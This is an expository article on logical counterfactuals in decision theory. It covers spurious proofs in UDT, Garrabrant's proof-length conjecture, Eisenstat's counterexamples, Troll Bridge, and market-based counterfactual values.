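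The same reasoning can lead an agent to make a bad choice. Suppose action 1 pays 5 and action 2 pays 10, and let s be the sentence "action 1 pays 5, and if the agent does anything else, it receives at most 5". The agent first looks for a proof of s with at most k symbols, and takes action 1 if it finds one. If it does, s is true, because action 1 pays 5 and the second half holds vacuously. T can therefore prove "if s has a proof of at most k symbols, then s". By the bounded theorem, s has such a proof when k is large enough, so the agent finds it and takes 5 instead of 10.

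*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* tries to construct an agent of this kind that receives such a proof from a malicious proof searcher. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses by considering what follows from each possible output of its program.) The post credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger. The agent makes no logical mistake and proves only true sentences, but it goes wrong by treating "if the agent does anything else, it receives at most 5" as information about what would happen if it did something else.

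### Proof length as a guide to what would have happened

An agent needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it may not take. The implication "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" doesn't express this, because it is true whenever A() is not 1. In May 2015, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that when "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B", B is what would really have happened if A had been true. He didn't formally define what would "really" have happened, and he left "much shorter" vague so that a single pair of sentences could be a counterexample.

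The idea works in simple cases. Suppose action 1 yields a utility of 5 and action 2 yields 10. The statement that gives the correct utility for action 1, "if A() = 1, then U() = 5", can be proved in a few lines by reading the code of U. Proving "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" takes longer, because one must show that the agent does not take action 1, which usually means tracing its whole search.

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which it gives the wrong one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it in this form:

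```
U():  when A() = 1:  10 if PA is consistent, 0 if it is not
      when A() = 2:  5

A():  1 if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10"
      2 if it does not
```

Nobody could run these two programs, because both depend on searches without a limit, but PA can reason about their definitions. PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0". To see why, suppose that A() = 1 and U() is not 0, and reason as follows within PA:

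1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so by its code PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
3. PA can confirm that this proof exists, so PA proves A() = 1, and hence U() = 10.
4. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".
5. It is therefore consistent to add "A() = 1 and U() is not 0" to PA.

The theory in step 5 is PA plus the supposition, which is the theory we have been reasoning in. It has proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition.

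If PA also proved "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", it would prove A() = 1 and then both U() = 0 and U() = 10. PA is consistent, so it does not prove this implication, and the agent takes action 2 and receives 5. PA also does not prove "if A() = 1, then U() is not 0", because in some models of PA the sentence "PA is inconsistent" holds, and there the agent takes action 1 and receives 0. So PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" but has no proof of any length of the opposite implication. Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent.

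Both conclusions seem wrong. PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so action 1 should have yielded 10. Even if we should be less confident about an impossible case and divide our belief between 0 and 10, it would be strange for a good account of these cases to be certain of the less plausible answer.

Eisenstat attributes the problem to reasoning backwards from effect to cause. The proof search causes the agent's action, but in step 2 we infer from the action that the search succeeded. This inference is valid, because if we learned that the agent had taken action 1, we should conclude that its search had succeeded. But to work out what would happen if the agent took action 1, we want to change the action and leave its causes alone. In causal models, we do this by cutting the links between an event and its causes, so that a hypothetical change to the event affects only what comes later.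 Eisenstat's example shows that we lack a good counterpart of this operation in logic.

The example still works when both sentences have proofs. Suppose the agent only searches for proofs of at most n symbols. The argument for "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" still holds, and its proof has on the order of log n symbols because its length depends on n only through the expression for n. PA now also proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", since one can trace the search, find that it fails, and conclude that A() is not 1. Any proof of this second sentence must have more than n symbols, or the agent would have found it, so the wrong answer has a proof exponentially shorter than any proof of the right one.

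Adding an axiom to the agent's theory helps it with one world but does not remove the backward reasoning. If the agent searches for proofs in PA + Con(PA) while U() still depends on the consistency of PA, it quickly proves that action 1 yields 10 and takes it. But if U() depends instead on the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the original argument applies again.

*Troll Bridge* retells the problem as a story. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if and only if the traveller crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in the traveller's logic. A traveller who reasons like Eisenstat's agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, and so does not cross, although the bridge is safe. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* recounts that Eisenstat offered this as an argument for causal decision theory, broadly meaning any theory that evaluates actions with its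 own account of what would happen rather than by ordinary implication. Its author was sceptical of the argument for a long time. Such a theory solves the problem only if somebody supplies the account, and the proof-length conjecture was an attempt to supply one.

### Reasoning from inconsistent assumptions

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the conjecture by adding something we know to the assumptions, namely that PA is consistent. Together with A() = 1, this makes the assumptions contradictory, because the agent actually takes action 2. Every statement then has a proof, but some statements have much shorter proofs than others.

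For a set of assumptions S, let d_S(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* defines the value of φ given S as

ν_S(φ) = d_S(¬φ) / (d_S(¬φ) + d_S(φ)).

If φ has a proof of 100 symbols and its negation has none shorter than 9,900, the value of φ is 0.99. If S is consistent and proves φ, d_S(¬φ) is infinite, and we set the value to 1.

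In Eisenstat's example, S contains PA, Con(PA) and A() = 1. From these, U() = 10 can be derived in a few lines by reading the code of U. The known derivation of U() = 0 is much longer because it goes through a proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So the value of U() = 10 should be near 1, as we want, although there might be a shorter derivation of U() = 0. The revised conjecture was that, given enough consistency axioms to settle what the agent does, the payoff with a high value is the one the agent would really have received. It applied to agents and worlds that, like Eisenstat's, can be defined in terms of what PA and its extensions prove.

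The values are informative only when S has no short proof of a contradiction. If S has a proof of a contradiction that is L symbols long, then any φ has a proof only slightly longer than L, so no value can be very close to 0 or 1 unless φ or its negation has a proof far shorter than L. The post treats this as a possible advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what mathematics would look like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its known proof is so long, but very little if a simple arithmetic fact were false. However, the values do not account for how mathematicians before Bertrand Russell found his paradox reasoned coherently from axioms about sets that lead to a contradiction in a few lines.

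An update at the top of the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to the revised conjecture too. In a discussion attached to *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, he said there was nothing deep about it, because it is easy to produce statements that are difficult to evaluate.

For example, let X be a false bounded sentence that can only be refuted by a very long calculation. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves X, and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 gives U() = 10 if X is true and U() = 0 if X is false. Assume Con(PA) and A() = 1. The agent's code then implies that PA proves X. A consistent PA proves no false bounded sentence, so X is true and U() = 10. This derivation takes a few pages at most, while deriving U() = 0 requires refuting X, which takes far longer. The value of U() = 10 is therefore near 1, although X is false and action 1 would have given U() = 0.

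In the earlier example, assuming Con(PA) made the right derivation short. Here the same assumption provides the last step of the wrong derivation, which again begins by inferring from the action that the agent's search succeeded. Adding better premises does not rule out proofs that infer a cause from its effect.

One could accept the result and say that if the agent had taken action 1, X would have been true. One reason to do so is that a second program elsewhere might take the same action as the agent because it checks the same X. If we suppose the agent acts differently, we may want the second program to act differently too, and that seems to require some reasoning from the action back to X. But it is difficult to let the supposition affect the second program without changing the truth of X everywhere else, including in U().

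In the same discussion, Eisenstat considers a network of causes and effects among logical statements. The easy way to build one is to put the agent's decision first and everything else after it. This network works wherever choosing by proofs works, but it fails on his original example because it treats whatever provably follows from an action as an effect of that action. A better network would need a different order, and he is pessimistic about finding one. It seems absurd to him that there would be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

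Proof length might supply such an order, with shorter proofs counting as earlier. Daniel Satanove objected that this describes only an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length. An agent with a more directed search would learn the same theorems in a different order.

Eisenstat also mentions that attempts to interpret the original conjecture through causal networks did not quite work. One obstacle is that provability lacks a property of causal models without loops. In such a model, if setting Y to y would make W equal w, and setting W to w would make Y equal y, then Y already equals y and W already equals w. But PA can prove that Con(PA) and the statement that a certain polynomial equation has no solution imply each other, without proving either one.

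### A market for impossible cases

*Counterfactual Induction* puts values based on proof length into a market like that of a logical inductor. An ordinary inductor already gives the conditional probability of φ given A, which is the price of "φ and A" divided by the price of A. But when A is false and belongs to a list of refutable sentences that can be generated efficiently, its price falls close to 0 long before a refutation appears. Suppose the price of A is 0.0001 and that of "φ and A" is 0.00009, which gives φ a conditional probability of 90%. A trader can reduce this to 10%, at almost no cost, by pushing the second price down to 0.00001. People seem to imagine that A is true and ask what follows, rather than divide one probability by another, as when we judge how a shortage of timber in Estonia would affect the price of pencils.

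The new market therefore needs a direct value for φ on the assumption A. The post first considers

V_A(φ) = (length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) / (length of the shortest contradiction from A).

If deriving a contradiction takes 10,000 symbols from A but only 100 from A together with φ, the value of φ is about 0.01. If A is consistent but refutes φ, the denominator is infinite, so the value is 0.

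This definition has two defects. If A is consistent and doesn't refute φ, both lengths are infinite and the ratio is undefined. If neither φ nor its negation shortens the proof of a contradiction from A, both sentences have the value 1. Because both values are high, traders cannot profit as the price of φ rises and falls, so nothing forces the price to settle.

The post therefore uses a ratio of this kind only as an upper limit and adds four requirements. Sentences that are equivalent by Boolean logic, given A, have equal values. The values of φ and "not φ" add up to 1. A has the value 1. The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ, because one can refute "φ or ψ" by refuting each part. The author showed that some assignment satisfies everything except the last requirement, as long as A doesn't contradict itself by Boolean logic alone. The author did not prove that all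 five are consistent with one another, and asked readers for counterexamples.

Even if the requirements are consistent, the resulting prices cannot in general be probabilities. Take four events, exactly one of which must happen. The last three requirements allow every single event, every pair and every group of three to have the value 1/2. The probabilities that the four groups of three contain the event that happens must add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups, but their values add up to only 2. A trader who buys one share in each of these groups pays $2, receives $3 and can repeat the trade indefinitely. The market can avoid such losses only if its prices follow the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up.

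In the comments, a reader objected to the denominator in the revised upper limit. This denominator is the length of the shortest contradiction reachable from A together with any sentence that follows from A. Since A is inconsistent, one such sentence is itself a contradiction, which would make the denominator tiny. The author replied that only sentences that follow by Boolean logic alone count. The reader then pointed out that the ratio for each of these sentences is at least 1, and doubted that anyone would want values above 1. This second objection is less serious because the ratio is only an upper limit, and the other requirements keep the values from exceeding 1.

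Another reader asked what happens when there are short proofs both from φ to ψ and from ψ to φ. The author answered that if both have relatively long disproofs, each should have a high value on the assumption of the other. In the bounded form of Eisenstat's example, the agent's code gives short proofs in both directions between "A() = 1" and "the agent's proof search succeeded". The search determines the action, not the other way around. But because both values are high, an agent considering action 1 cannot tell from them which sentence it should hold fixed.
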